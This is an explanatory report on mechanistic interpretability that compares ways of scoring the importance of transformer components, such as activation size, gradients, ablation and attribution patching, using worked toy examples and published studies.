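# Measuring the importance of neural network components whose function is unknown

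## Transformer components and what "important" could mean

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the internal computations of neural networks to explain their behavior. Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer has many parts, and training, rather than a human designer, determines what each one does. Researchers therefore often have to rank the parts by an importance score before they know what the parts do. They can base this score on the size of a part's output, how sensitive the model's result is to that output, or the damage caused by removing the part. These methods can rank quite different parts highest.

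### The parts and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Inside a transformer every token has a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts out as a code for the token called its embedding and changes from layer to layer. This running vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a plain sum: at any depth, the stream equals the embedding plus everything that earlier parts of the network have added. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the sum as

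h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for layers k = 1 to ℓ

where h_0 is the embedding, and Attn_k and MLP_k are the outputs of the two halves of layer k. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that mostly reweights the terms.) The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

In this report, a component is any part of a transformer that researchers can score separately, and its activation is the number or vector it produces on a given input. The largest component in common use is the layer, which contains an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block.

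The attention module consists of several parallel attention heads. Each head moves information between tokens by computing a weight for each token it can draw on, taking a weighted sum of transformed copies of those tokens' vectors, and adding the result to the current token's stream. The heads in a layer do not depend on each other and their outputs are added together, so it makes sense to score them one at a time. *NIRVANA* (2025), a paper on compressing language models, gives typical sizes of 4,096 numbers for the stream and 32 heads per layer, each working in 128 dimensions.

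An MLP block handles each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the width of the stream. Each number in the middle is the activation of one neuron. According to Elhage and colleagues, an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so a model with a 4,096-dimensional stream would have 16,384 neurons in every layer.

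Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity, so many researchers now look for learned features, which are units that the architecture does not define. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines a feature as a direction in the space of activations. A common way to find these directions is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A feature's activation is the amount of its direction in that sum.

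### Metric and gradient

Every importance score here except activation size needs a metric, a single number for judging the model's output. One metric is loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the text. Another is the logit difference. A transformer gives every possible next token a raw score called a logit, and the logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a particular wrong one. For example, after "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

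The gradient of the metric with respect to an activation is the rate at which the metric changes when the activation changes very slightly. If raising an activation by 0.01 raises the metric by 0.02, the gradient is 2. When a component's activation is a vector, the gradient is also a vector, and researchers have to reduce it to one number, for instance by taking its length. Gradients take little compute, since one backward pass through the network gives them for all components.

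### Too many parts, too few explanations

Pythia-2.8B, an open research model that is small by current standards, has 1,024 attention heads, according to *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026). Neurons are far more numerous. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of every neuron in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and then to score the explanations. OpenAI's announcement of the work gave the total as 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 of them, about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly.

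Even a good score may be weak evidence that an explanation is correct. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested the same explanations in two ways: whether a neuron is active on all and only the inputs its explanation describes, and whether intervening on the neuron changes the model's behaviour as the explanation implies. The most confident explanations had high error rates on the first test and little or no causal effect on the second.

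Attention heads are better understood, and the common remark that most of them have no known function needs some qualification. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) took 2,224 heads from two models, listed the tokens that each head transforms most strongly and the tokens it turns them into, and used GPT-4o to look for a pattern. GPT-4o found one in 60 to 96 per cent of heads in the middle and upper layers and in 20 to 60 per cent in the early and last layers. In 80 per cent of cases, human checkers agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern. But the method covers only operations that pairs of tokens can express, and it ignores the half of the head that determines which tokens to draw on. Heads also have several functions, and the method found further ones for every head that earlier studies had already named. So a label such as "maps countries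 to capitals" can be accurate and still leave open what the head contributes on a particular input.

Meanwhile, people have to choose which components to study, keep or monitor. A researcher tracing one behaviour cannot study a thousand heads by hand. An engineer who prunes a model to make it cheaper to run must decide what to keep, so *NIRVANA* sets out to compare the influence of removing one head with that of removing one MLP neuron. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, list monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition as one of the field's goals, and someone must pick the signals a monitor records. The researcher, the engineer and the person designing the monitor would all like a ranking that does not presuppose an explanation, although picking components this way could be criticised as circular.

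### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network has four components, A, B, C and D, each of which produces one number, and suppose that the rest of the network combines them like this:

output = min(D, 1) + max(B, C) + 0·A

The metric here is the output itself. On one input, A = 10, B = 3, C = 2.9 and D = 5. Then min(5, 1) is 1 and max(3, 2.9) is 3. A adds nothing, so the output is 1 + 3 = 4.

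Raising each number by 0.01 in turn gives the gradients. With B at 3.01 the output becomes 4.01, so B has a gradient of 1. Raising A, C or D leaves the output at 4, because A is multiplied by zero, C at 2.91 is still below B, and D at 5.01 is still above the cap of 1. Setting each number to zero in turn gives the removal scores. Removing D lowers the output to 3. Removing B lowers it to 3.9, because C becomes the maximum. Removing A or C leaves it at 4.

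| Component | Activation size | Absolute gradient | Drop in output when set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| C | 2.9 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 1 |

Each column ranks a different component first. A is the largest but has no effect, because the rest of the network multiplies it by zero. D has zero gradient, yet removing it lowers the output the most. Its value of 5 is far above the cap, so a small change has no effect, but setting it to zero lowers the output by 1. B has the only nonzero gradient, but removing it lowers the output by just 0.1, because C has almost the same value and takes its place. C is nearly as large as B but scores zero on both of the other measures, because the maximum passes on only the larger of the two.

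The case of A could arise in a real transformer. Elhage and colleagues point out that heads work in small subspaces of the residual stream and can easily write to ones that do not overlap, so a later component may read none of an earlier one's output, however large that output is. *Beyond Head Importance* (2026), a study of video transformers, likewise argues that a head's importance may depend on what the downstream network does with its signal. Gradient and removal measures can also differ in trained models. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) found a mean rank correlation of only 0.27 between them in small transformers that sort numbers.

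The question "Which component is most important?" has three answers in the table because it doesn't specify what "important" means. Activation size measures what a component emits, regardless of its effect on the output. The gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the component, and the last column measures how the output changes when the component is removed completely.

### What an importance claim has to fix

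Barez and colleagues define the importance of a component by intervention, and their definition shows what is missing. In words:

importance of S = average over inputs x of [ metric of the model on x − metric of the model on x with S's activation replaced ]

Computing the importance of a component S requires deciding where S begins and ends, what replaces its activation, which metric to use, and which inputs to average over. A claim that S is important is incomplete unless it specifies all four. A gradient score requires the same choices, except that the change to the activation is very small.

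Researchers have to choose where one component ends and another begins because, as Sharkey and colleagues argue, networks do not naturally divide into neurons, heads or layers. In the toy network, someone could treat the whole of max(B, C) as one component. Setting it to zero would lower the output by 3, and D would no longer rank first. Researchers face a similar choice when they pick out certain connections between components as a circuit (a small subnetwork said to carry out one behaviour). They can test exactly those connections, or they can keep every outgoing connection of the components where those connections start. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that keeping every outgoing connection inflated a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

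The change made to the component matters just as much. Setting D to zero costs 1, but replacing it with 2 would cost nothing.

If the toy network's output counts only as a pass or a fail, the importance of a component depends on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 3.5, removing D causes a failure and removing B does not. With a pass mark of 3.95, removing either one causes a failure, so two components whose earlier scores differed by a factor of ten are now tied. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows that even small differences in the metric can matter in practice. It re-examines a well-known circuit in GPT-2 for completing sentences like the one about John and Mary. The circuit's score is the percentage of the model's logit difference that remains when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, meaning they overwrite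 those activations with uninformative values. Taking the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave a substantially higher score than averaging over all the prompts and then taking the percentage.

Importance scores also depend on the inputs, which are perhaps the easiest factor to forget. Suppose the toy network gets a second input with A = 10, B = 3, C = 3.2 and D = 0.4. The output is now 3.6. C is now larger than B, and D is below its cap, so C and D each have a gradient of 1 and B has a gradient of 0. Removing D lowers the output by 0.4, removing C lowers it by 0.2, and removing B doesn't change it. Averaged over the two inputs, the removal scores are 0.7 for D, 0.1 for C and 0.05 for B, which puts C ahead of B. The average gradients of B, C and D are all 0.5, so the three components tie, whereas the first input alone put one clearly ahead.

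Results from trained models also depend on the choice of inputs. Miller and colleagues found that the GPT-2 circuit scored consistently higher when the answer was the second of the two names in the opening clause than when it was the first. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a single task, copying a token from earlier in the sequence, and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The 75 circuits they extracted from five models differed in structure between frequency bands, and the circuits for rare tokens were systematically larger. Yet the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance in every model but the smallest. Repeated extractions within the same band also differed. So a connection can look important for one set of inputs and dispensable for another even when the underlying computation has not changed.

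These choices vary a good deal between published studies. Miller and colleagues break an ablation test into six decisions, plus the choice of metric. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all six decisions the same way. The circuit in GPT-2 originally scored 87 per cent, but some other reasonable settings gave it scores above 100 per cent or below zero.

A claim that states its terms can be short. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced by collider experiments. The components are its sixteen attention heads, the change is to set a head's output to zero, the metric is the mean logit difference, and the inputs are jets. Over five separately trained copies, two heads stood out, with average drops of 1.491 and 1.469. The paper uses these scores only to pick candidates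 for further tests. That seems right, because the gap between the top two is smaller than the error on either (about 0.05), so their order could easily reverse in another five copies.

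## Activation size as a measure of importance

Activation size takes the least computation of any importance score. A researcher runs the model on a sample of text, records each component's activations, and summarises the numbers. This takes one forward pass (an ordinary run of the model) per input and requires no gradients, labelled data or decision about which model output matters. Removing neurons one at a time would take a separate run for each neuron, so people who have to score every component often start with activation size.

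### Ways of measuring size

There are at least four common scores for a component that produces a single number, such as a neuron. Suppose neuron P has an activation of 5 on each of four tokens, while neuron Q has activations of 0, 0, 0 and 12.

| Score | Definition | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute activation | average of the absolute values | 5 | 3 |
| Norm over tokens | square root of the sum of squares | 10 | 12 |
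| Variance | average squared distance from the mean | 0 | 27 |
| Firing frequency | share of tokens with a nonzero activation | 100% | 25% |

P ranks first on two of the scores and Q on the other two. Squaring favours Q because it gives more weight to rare, large values, and P has zero variance because it never changes. Such scores are older than large language models. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier pruning methods that used the percentage of zero activations or the mean activation.

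An attention head outputs a vector at each token, so researchers usually measure its activation size by averaging the vector's length, or norm, over tokens. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) then divides this by the average for all heads in the same layer and counts a head as inactive if the result is below a threshold of 0.1. This assumes that a head with a small output changes the residual stream very little, so zeroing it should reduce accuracy little or not at all. Another option is to divide the head's norm by the norm of the residual stream it writes to.

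### Weight size times activation norm

Sun, Liu and colleagues proposed a score called Wanda, which ranks single weights instead of whole components. For the weight W_ij that connects input j to output i of a matrix, the score is

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

where ‖X_j‖ is the norm of input j over all tokens in the sample. Suppose an output is 0.5·x₁ + 1·x₂, with x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 1. Pruning by weight size alone removes the 0.5 and changes the output by 5. Wanda gives the two weights scores of 5 and 1, so it removes the second one and changes the output by only 1.

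The Wanda score works here because it measures the exact effect of removing a weight on the output of its matrix, rather than just size. Setting W_ij to zero changes output i on each token by W_ij times input j, and the score is the norm of these changes across tokens. It doesn't account for what later layers do with that output.

Sun, Liu and colleagues removed half the weights in the linear layers of LLaMA-7B and measured perplexity, a version of loss in which lower is better. The intact model's perplexity was 5.68. Pruning by weight size raised it to 17.29, and Wanda raised it to only 7.26. SparseGPT, a more elaborate method that also adjusts the remaining weights, reached 7.22, but its pruning scores took 203 seconds to compute, compared with about half a second for Wanda's. Wanda used 128 text sequences, but reached 7.66 with only one.

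Much of Wanda's advantage over weight size came from the choice of which weights to compare with each other. Ranking all the weights in a layer together by size gave the perplexity of 17.29. Ranking them by size only against others with the same input lowered it to 8.86, without any information about activations. Wanda's perplexity rose from 7.26 to 7.95 when the researchers ranked weights across a whole layer instead of within each output.

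### Why size and effect come apart

A large output has no effect if later components don't read the direction it points in, as with component A in the toy network. Most current models also rescale the stream before each block reads it. In a common version, the block receives √d · h/‖h‖, where h is the token's vector and d is its number of entries. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) points out that attention then depends mainly on the vector's direction, not its length. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, no entry can exceed 64 after this step, even if it was 2,000 before. A huge entry still matters, partly because it makes all the other entries smaller after rescaling.

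A large activation may also be constant. If neuron P always outputs 5, recording it gives no information about the current input. P could still be essential to the network, because later layers may rely on that 5 as they would on a bias (a constant that a layer adds to its output).

Sizes also vary with depth. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) measured the output of each attention and MLP block in several models. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 such blocks, block 4 writes extreme values into a few dimensions of the residual stream for certain tokens. The stream is a running sum, so these values persist until block 62 cancels them by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign. The blocks in between typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller in those dimensions. Ranking blocks by their largest output would therefore put blocks 4 and 62 near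 the top for almost any task.

Dividing by the norm of the stream doesn't fully solve this. Suppose a head writes a vector of norm 3. If the token's stream contains one entry of 2,600, the head's relative norm is about 0.1 per cent. If all 4,096 entries are 0.2, the stream has a norm of 12.8 and the head's relative norm is 23 per cent. Comparing heads within one layer, on similar tokens, avoids most of the problem, but it doesn't rank heads across the whole model.

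### Massive activations

Some very large activations are essential to the model. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as an entry in the stream whose absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622, against a median of 0.2. For a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 entries in the stream at a middle layer were massive. They were always in the same two dimensions, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break.

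The researchers overwrote these four values at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run normally. Setting them to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity and lowered average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm. This control compares the largest activations with typical ones, so it doesn't show what zeroing the next largest would do. Setting the four massive activations to their averages over 100 sequences also did no harm, with perplexity still at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94 per cent.

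So the model depends on these values being large but not on their variation. The largest activation had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, which is small relative to the mean but far larger than the 0.3 for a median-sized activation. A ranking by raw variance would therefore put it near the top, even though its variation has no measurable use.

Sun, Chen and colleagues argue that massive activations act as biases for attention. Many attention heads put most of their attention on the tokens that have these activations, a pattern called an attention sink. A model the researchers trained with explicit bias terms in its attention modules did not develop massive activations.

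Later work supports the dependence but complicates the explanation. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning in the Attention Propagator*, clamped the three most extreme dimensions throughout GPT-2, Pythia-410m and Llama-3-8B. Loss rose from 3.8 to 8.3 in GPT-2, from 3.4 to 9.2 in Pythia-410m and from 3.2 to 14.1 in Llama-3-8B, while clamping random dimensions added at most 0.18. In Llama-3-8B the share of attention on the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049, so the attention sink almost disappeared. The sink survived in the other two models, so the damage to them must have had another cause. The experiment used only eight sequences, and clamping whole dimensions is a harsher change than overwriting four numbers.

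Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch to see which design choices produce extreme activations. Their standard model had a largest activation of 3,818 and a perplexity of 10.1. Adding a normalisation step after each block cut the largest activation to 520, with a perplexity of 9.8. Switching off weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, raised the largest activation to 12,275 and slightly worsened perplexity to 10.4. Zeroing massive activations ruins a model that has them, but a model with a different design can predict text equally well with much smaller ones, so their importance depends on the particular trained network rather than the task.

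Researchers also disagree about why massive activations form. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* proposes that they steady the gradients during training, and reports a change to training that greatly reduced them while leaving attention sinks in place. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a single channel in the input to one MLP block controls whether a token develops them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the affected tokens have vectors of ordinary size before the block that creates the massive activations. The size of the vector entering the block therefore does little to predict an effect that the rest of the model depends on.

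### Super weights

A single weight can be equally critical, and size is a poor way to identify it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one weight in Llama-7B to zero. Average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 70.11 to 35.14 per cent, and perplexity rose from 5.67 to 1,211. When they instead kept that weight and zeroed the 7,000 largest others, some of which were larger than it, accuracy was 69.22 per cent and perplexity was 6.08.

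The researchers used activation size to find the weight, which sits in the second matrix of an early MLP block. Each output of this matrix is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights. If one output and one input are both far larger than the rest, that input multiplied by the weight connecting them probably accounts for most of the output. The researchers ran a single prompt, looked for a layer where both an input and an output spiked, and used the positions of the spikes to locate the weight. Removing the weight shrank the model's massive activation by 75 per cent. Restoring that activation by hand recovered only about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy, so the weight also matters in other ways.

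Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test in five models at the positions that Yu and colleagues had published, and perplexity rose enormously in all five. In five other models they zeroed the two largest weights instead and found no measurable effect. One of those models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had larger top weights (1.20) than OLMo-1B (0.83), where removing two super weights was catastrophic. They take this as evidence that the phenomenon is not universal. But the search method also differed, since nobody looked for activation spikes in the second group. The safer conclusion is that weight size does not identify super weights, and that the second group may or may not have some.

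Subramanian and colleagues also ran 1,000 text samples through OLMo-1B and found the same nine weight positions among those producing the largest spikes in every sample. Measuring spike size had therefore identified weights that the model uses all the time. This is useful to someone compressing the model, who must not damage those weights, but it doesn't help a researcher find the components behind one particular behaviour.

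### Projecting onto the output direction

Size leaves out direction, and one repair is to measure a component's output only along the direction that affects the answer. A transformer computes each logit by taking the dot product of the final stream vector with a fixed vector for that token. The logit difference between answers a and b is therefore the dot product of the stream with w = W_a − W_b. Because the stream is a sum, a component that writes h directly contributes

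Δ = w · h

apart from the final normalisation. Suppose w = (0, 1), one head writes (10, 0.1) and another writes (0, 2). The first head's norm is five times the second's, but their projections are 0.1 and 2. The sign is also informative, because a negative projection pushes towards answer b.

This still takes only one forward pass, though someone now has to choose the two answers. Its main weakness is that it counts only the direct path to the output, so a head that supplies information to a later head can be essential and still have a projection near zero. Massive activations are also a problem. Block 4 and block 62 of Llama 2 7B write nearly opposite values in the extreme dimensions, so their projections from those dimensions would roughly cancel, even though the values affect attention in every layer between the two blocks.

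### An influence score for attention heads

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) combine this projection with a measure of how much a head contributes to the stream. They studied a 12-layer classifier that labels prompts as benign or as prompt injections, which are attempts to hijack a language model with hostile instructions. Their influence score for a head is

S = Δ · C · α

where Δ is the projection onto the difference between the "injection" and "benign" logits, C is the head's share of its layer's attention output, and α is the layer's share of the contributions from all layers. They base the shares on a measure called proximity:

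proximity(z, r) = max(‖r‖₁ − ‖z − r‖₁, 0)

Here z is a component's output, r is the vector it helps to form, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Each component's share is its proximity divided by the sum of all the components' proximities.

For example, suppose two heads write (3, 0) and (1, 1), so that r = (4, 1). Their proximities are 5 − 2 = 3 and 5 − 3 = 2, so their shares are 0.6 and 0.4. If w = (1, 2), both heads have a projection of 3. With α = 0.5, their influence scores are 0.9 and 0.6. The first head scores 50 per cent higher, even though both add the same amount to the logit difference. The projection already grows with the size of the output, so multiplying by C counts size a second time. This might help if heads with a larger share also have larger indirect effects, but nothing in the formula implies that they do.

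Bouger and colleagues tested the score by ablating the top six heads under each of three criteria, using 30,000 prompts, about two-thirds of them benign. They chose one set of heads for correctly detected attacks and another for correctly recognised benign prompts. The table shows the drop in F1, which balances missed attacks against false alarms, and the number of correct decisions lost. A negative number means the model got more prompts right after ablation.

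| Heads chosen for | Criterion | Drop in F1 | Correct attack detections lost | Correct benign decisions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected attacks | Influence score | 0.014 | 257 | −50 |
| Detected attacks | Projection only | 0.009 | 161 | −32 |
| Detected attacks | Contribution only | 0.007 | 117 | −8 |
| Benign prompts | Influence score | 0.009 | 138 | 9 |
| Benign prompts | Projection only | 0.015 | 273 | −47 |
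| Benign prompts | Contribution only | 0.009 | 130 | 8 |

Ablating the heads chosen by influence score did the most damage in the first group, while ablating those chosen by projection alone did the most in the second. Within each group, the best and worst criteria differ by at most 0.007 in F1, on one model and one dataset. Ablating the heads chosen for benign prompts had almost no effect on those prompts. Removing the six with the highest influence scores lost 9 correct decisions out of roughly 20,000. The paper attributes the modest drops to redundancy and concludes that the score identifies components with a measurable causal role. But the comparison includes no randomly chosen heads, so it is unclear whether ablating any six of the model's 144 heads would have done about as much damage.

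## Gradients as a measure of importance

Unlike activation size, a gradient depends on everything between a component and the output. But researchers use "gradient" for three different scores: the size of the gradient on a component's weights, the gradient on its activation, and the gradient multiplied by the activation. Each can rank the same components in a different order.

### Three scores called "the gradient"

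Suppose a neuron multiplies one input x by one weight w, so its activation is a = w·x. Let g be the gradient of the metric with respect to a. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the weight is g·x. Here are three such neurons:

| Neuron | x | w | Activation a | Gradient on activation g | Gradient on weight g·x | Gradient times activation g·a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
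| F | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| G | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 |

E has the largest weight gradient because its input is large. The metric is most sensitive to G's activation, but that activation is so small that removing it would change little. If the rest of the network were linear, setting an activation to zero would lower the metric by exactly g·a, so removing F would lower it the most.

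The weight gradient measures how the metric would respond to a slight change in the weight. Training algorithms use it to update the weight, but it doesn't measure how much the model relies on the component. In a fully trained model, the loss gradient on each weight averages roughly zero over the training data, even if the weight is important. A score based on this gradient therefore has to take its size on each input before averaging.

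Guo and Sheridan (2026), in *Greedy-Gnorm*, do this for attention heads. A head has query and key matrices, which determine the tokens it draws on, and a value matrix, which determines what it takes from them. Their score is

S = N_Q · N_K · N_V

where each N is the norm of the gradient on one of these matrices, averaged over inputs. Their metric is the length of the model's output vector, though they note that the loss would also work. They remove the head with the lowest score, recompute all the scores and repeat, because removing one head changes the gradients on the others, even in other layers.

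They used this method to remove about 80 per cent of the heads in a version of BERT (an older Google language model) trained to classify financial sentiment, which lowered accuracy from 96.82 to 90.08 per cent. The method generally did better than random removal and better than attention entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention. But Guo and Sheridan computed the entropy scores only once, at the start, so some of the advantage may come from recomputing scores rather than from the gradients. They also didn't compare their score with gradient times activation.

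Multiplying the norms can underrate a head that always attends to the same token, because its query and key gradients can be tiny even if the information it copies is essential. With norms of 0.01, 0.01 and 10, such a head would score 0.001, while a head with three norms of 0.2 would score 0.008. Ye also found a weak correlation between gradient norms and removal effects in small sorting transformers, which is another reason not to treat a norm as a measure of reliance.

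### Gradient times activation

The product in the last column of the table is the basis of a widely used score for attention heads. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, derived it by multiplying each head's output A by a number ξ. At ξ = 1 the model runs normally, and at ξ = 0 the head is gone. A first-order Taylor estimate, which extends the slope at ξ = 1 in a straight line, predicts the loss L without the head:

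L(ξ = 0) ≈ L(ξ = 1) − ∂L/∂ξ

Since the head contributes ξ·A, the chain rule gives ∂L/∂ξ = A · ∂L/∂A, where the dot multiplies matching entries and adds them up. The predicted change in loss from removing the head is therefore −A · ∂L/∂A. The importance score is the size of this prediction, averaged over inputs:

I = average over inputs of | A · ∂L/∂A |

This score doesn't depend on the scale of the activations. Doubling a head's output and halving the weights applied to it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The head's activation would double and the gradient on it would halve, so their product would stay the same.

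Michel and colleagues found it crucial to take the absolute value on each input before averaging. Suppose removing a head would raise the loss by 0.5 on half the inputs and lower it by 0.5 on the other half. The signed average is 0, while the average absolute value is 0.5. The average absolute value is more useful for finding out whether the head does anything, though an engineer who cares only about average loss might reasonably prefer the signed average.

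They also divided the scores in each layer by the norm of that layer's scores, which makes heads in different layers harder to compare. If the heads in one layer score 3 and 4 and those in another score 0.3 and 0.4, both pairs become 0.6 and 0.8, and the tenfold difference between the layers disappears.

Michel and colleagues could prune about 20 per cent of the heads in a translation model and 40 per cent of those in BERT with no noticeable loss of performance by removing the lowest-scoring heads first. Ranking heads by the measured drop in accuracy or translation quality when each was removed alone gave worse results, even though the gradient score only estimates the effect of removal. This is probably because accuracy and translation scores barely change when one head is removed, which leaves most heads nearly tied, whereas the loss changes at least slightly for almost every head.

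The score still works reasonably well on other kinds of data. JadAllah, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data*, trained 48-head transformers on 40 tabular datasets and removed 10, 20, 30 or 40 heads. Removing the lowest-scoring heads first preserved performance best in 116 of the 160 comparisons. Removing heads in random order did best in 33, about a fifth, and removing the highest-scoring heads first did best in 11.

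### Attribution patching

Gradient times activation estimates the effect of setting a component to zero. Researchers often want to know something more specific, such as which components make the model answer "Mary" instead of "John". They run the model on two inputs that differ only in the relevant respect and replace a component's activation on one with its activation on the other. This is activation patching, the reference measurement that the methods below try to approximate. Attribution patching estimates the result from a gradient:

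estimated change = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

Here a is the activation on the original input, a′ is the activation on the contrasting input, and M is the metric, with its gradient taken on the original input. The derivation is the same as before, except that the straight line from a now ends at a′ instead of zero. If a′ = 0, the formula gives the negative of gradient times activation.

For example, suppose a = (2, 1), a′ = (0, 3) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.1). The difference is (−2, 2), so the estimated change is −1 − 0.2 = −1.2. Setting the component to zero instead gives an estimate of −0.9, so the estimate depends on the choice of replacement here too.

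One backward pass gives the gradient for every component, because software starts at the metric and works back through the network one operation at a time, computing the gradient on every activation on the way to the first layer. Two forward passes supply the activations on the two inputs, and each component then needs only a subtraction and a dot product. Activation patching, by contrast, needs a separate forward pass for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron separately at each token.

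Attribution patching needs a metric whose gradient isn't zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) points out that this rules out the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far the model's output distribution has moved from the original. The divergence is zero for the unmodified model and can't be negative, so the unmodified model is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero and every component would therefore score zero.

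### When a small change misleads about a large one

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but patching often makes a large one. Suppose the metric is the sigmoid of an activation a, 1/(1 + e^(−a)), which rises from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends. If patching changes a from 6 to 0, the metric falls from 0.998 to 0.5, a change of −0.498. The gradient at a = 6 is only 0.0025. Multiplying it by −6, the change in a, gives an estimate of −0.015, about 3 per cent of the true change.

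One way to improve the estimate is to include the curvature, meaning how fast the gradient itself changes. With step δ, the second-order estimate is

M′·δ + ½·M″·δ²

where M′ is the gradient and M″ the curvature. At a = 6 this gives −0.015 − 0.044 = −0.059, which is still far too small, because the function is nearly flat there and its curvature is small too. Splitting the move into two steps of −3 and recomputing both derivatives at a = 3 gives about −0.34.

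Integrated gradients extend this idea by averaging the gradient along the whole path from a to a′ and then multiplying by the distance:

change = δ · ∫₀¹ M′(a + tδ) dt

For a single component this is exact, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change. In practice, researchers average the gradient at a few points. In the sigmoid example, the gradients at 5, 3 and 1 are 0.0066, 0.0452 and 0.1966. Their average is 0.0828, and multiplying it by −6 gives −0.497.

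| Method | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| First-order (attribution patching) | −0.015 |
| Second-order, one step | −0.059 |
| Second-order, two steps | −0.34 |
| Integrated gradients, three points | −0.497 |
| True change | −0.498 |

Integrated gradients also work for component D in the toy network, where D had a value of 5 and added min(D, 1) to the output. As D falls from 5 to 0, the gradient is 0 until D reaches 1, and 1 after that. The average gradient is 0.2, and multiplying it by the change in D, −5, gives the correct change in output, −1. A second-order correction at D = 5 would not help, because the function is flat there.

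If a researcher changes one component at a time, integrated gradients take more computation to estimate a number that activation patching gives exactly with one forward pass. They save time only when many components share the same passes. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) shares passes by scaling all the attention weights in a layer up from zero together, then scores each head by its largest attribution.

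Scaling components together changes what the score means. If the metric is a·b and both are 1, removing either one alone lowers the metric by 1, but scaling both together assigns 0.5 to each, because the method divides their joint effect between them. In pruning tests, the scores in *Self-Attention Attribution* ranked heads much better than measured accuracy drops did, but only about as well as gradient times activation, so the extra passes seem to have added little for that purpose.

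### Early evidence on the errors

Syed and colleagues compared attribution patching with activation patching on the connections of a small transformer that completes Python documentation. The fit was weak, with one set of scores accounting for 27 per cent of the variance in the other (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which they took to suggest that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

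That reading of the slope may be too strong. In an ordinary regression, scatter alone pulls the slope below 1, and with an R² of 0.27, two sets of scores with equal spread would give a slope of about 0.52. The researchers do have direct evidence of overestimation for a few outliers, where the metric levelled off as they moved the activation towards its patched value. The estimate can also be too small, as in the sigmoid example, where the gradient starts flat and steepens.

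Despite these errors, attribution patching recovered previously published circuits better overall than ACDC, a slower method based on activation patching. Recovering a circuit only requires separating its connections from the rest, which is possible even with quite inaccurate scores. Syed and colleagues caution that the published circuits are imperfect.

Kramár and colleagues looked for components that attribution patching misses and found two main causes of these false negatives. False negatives matter more than false positives because a researcher can check the highest-scoring components with activation patching but will probably never check the low-scoring ones.

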